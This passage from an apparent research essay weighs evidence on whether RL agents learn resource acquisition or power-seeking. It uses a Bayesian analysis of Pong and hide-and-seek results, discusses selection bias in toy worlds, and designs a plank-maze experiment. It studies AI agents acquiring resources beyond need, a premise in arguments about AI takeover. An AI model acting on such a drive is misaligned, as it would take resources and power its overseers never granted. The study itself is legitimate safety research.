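The frozen Pong agent failed in an altered game that newly trained agents won easily. Such a failure is only weak evidence about premise 4, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose we are 50 percent confident that training generally produces acquisition wherever acquisition increases reward. We then paint the planks blue, and a frozen mouse stops fetching them. Suppose the chance of this is 80 percent if the general claim is true, because the mouse may not recognize a blue plank, and 85 percent if the claim is false. Our confidence in the claim should fall from 50 percent to 0.80/(0.80 + 0.85), or about 48 percent.

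Suppose we train new mice with blue planks and they never learn to fetch them, although planks are still useful. If this would happen 10 percent of the time if the general claim is true and 70 percent of the time if it is false, our confidence in the claim should fall from 50 percent to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.70), or 12.5 percent. Skeptics would therefore do better to look for environments where acquisition is useful but new agents repeatedly fail to learn it. Hide-and-seek provides a few such cases, but other agents learned to lock away ramps under the same rules, so the training method probably caused the failures.

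### Worlds where acquisition pays

Researchers choose toy worlds in which something is worth acquiring, because the experiment would otherwise be uninteresting. They put keys in front of chests, give hiders time to lock things before the seekers can move, and make apples scarce. Hadshar's point about crude demonstrations applies here too. The published cases are a biased sample, so counting them would make acquisition seem more common than it is.

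Suppose that acquisition increases reward in 10 percent of the environments we could build, and that agents learn it in 80 percent of those. In a random sample of environments, we would see it in about 8 percent. If researchers instead build ten environments and choose nine of them so that acquisition increases reward, they would see it in about seven of the ten, even though the agents and training are the same.

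A biased choice of worlds badly inflates estimates of how often acquisition is useful, which is the subject of premise 3. It can still give a fair estimate of how well training finds a useful strategy, because agents in both samples learned to acquire in 80 percent of the worlds where acquisition was useful. That estimate is reliable only if researchers also report the runs in which acquisition would have been useful but no agent learned it. Baker and colleagues reported some such runs in hide-and-seek, but we can't know how many other researchers abandoned similar experiments without publishing them.

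Toy worlds could also make acquisition look less useful than it is elsewhere. A key in Keys and Chests only opens a chest, whereas money and computing power help with many kinds of tasks. Turner and colleagues suspect that more complex environments create stronger incentives to seek power. But most things in the real world already belong to someone, and taking them can have consequences that no toy world includes. The balance between these effects probably differs from one job to another, and we couldn't measure it by studying more hand-picked games.

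### A study that could tell the explanations apart

A better experiment would change how useful a resource is without changing anything else. The maze with planks would work well. Every maze would have six loose planks, and three ditches between the mouse and the cheese. Zero to three of the ditches would be open, and the rest would already have bridges. A plank would stay where the mouse laid it, so the mouse would need exactly as many planks as there were open ditches. Researchers would use each wall layout with zero, one, two and three open ditches, so a difference in behavior couldn't come from the layout.

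One group of mice would train only in mazes with all three ditches open, and another in mazes with zero, one, two or three open. The first group should still see bridges in training, over side ditches with nothing useful on the other side. Otherwise a mouse might ignore a bridge only because it had never seen one. The mazes would also contain useless gems, to test whether the mouse collects things in general. Only the cheese would earn a reward, and the discount factor and time limit would have to make long detours noticeably reduce the mouse's expected return.

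The researchers would freeze each mouse and count the planks it picks up. If u is the number of open ditches, they could fit the line

planks taken = a + b · u

A mouse that takes an average of 0.3, 1.2, 2.2 and 3.1 planks as u goes from 0 to 3 takes roughly what it needs, and has an a of about 0.3 and a b of about 0.9. A mouse that averages 5.8 planks at every value of u has an a of 5.8 and a b of 0. Average return might not reveal this difference if the detours were short.

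| Explanation | a, planks taken when none are needed | b, added planks per open ditch | Gems taken | Reaches the cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brittle skill | Low | Near 0 | Few | Rarely |
| Habit of fetching planks | High | Near 0 | Few, unless they resemble planks | Usually, but late |
| General drive to acquire | High | Near 0 | Many | Usually, but late |
| Acquisition as a means | Near 0 | Near 1 | Few | Usually |

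Some mice would step on planks by accident. To correct for this, the researchers could make the planks invisible in mazes where every ditch is bridged and count how many each mouse still picked up, as Langosco and colleagues did with invisible coins. They would also need many mice for each kind of training, since a single random seed can produce an unusual agent. They could test whether a and b still hold when the layout changes too by running the same mice, without further training, in mazes from a different generator.

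The retraining test should cover more than this one maze. Researchers could write a program that generates worlds with random rules, including which objects exist, what they do, whether agents can lock them and whether there is a rival. They would commit in advance to reporting every world it produced. In worlds small enough to solve exactly, they could calculate whether the best policy includes acquiring anything that isn't directly rewarded, then train new agents to see whether they learn to acquire it. This would give separate estimates of how often acquisition is part of the best policy and how often agents learn it. Because people would have written the program, the first estimate would describe only the worlds it generates.

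Repeating these experiments with larger networks and broader training would show whether a and b change as agents become more capable, which matters more for premise 4 than the result for any one agent. Language-model agents could play a version without words or familiar objects. If a fell toward 0 and b rose toward 1, the surplus collecting seen in small agents would be a poor guide to later systems, but those systems would be better at taking things that do help them. If a stayed high in capable agents that had often trained in mazes where planks were useless, skeptics would find the result much harder to explain.
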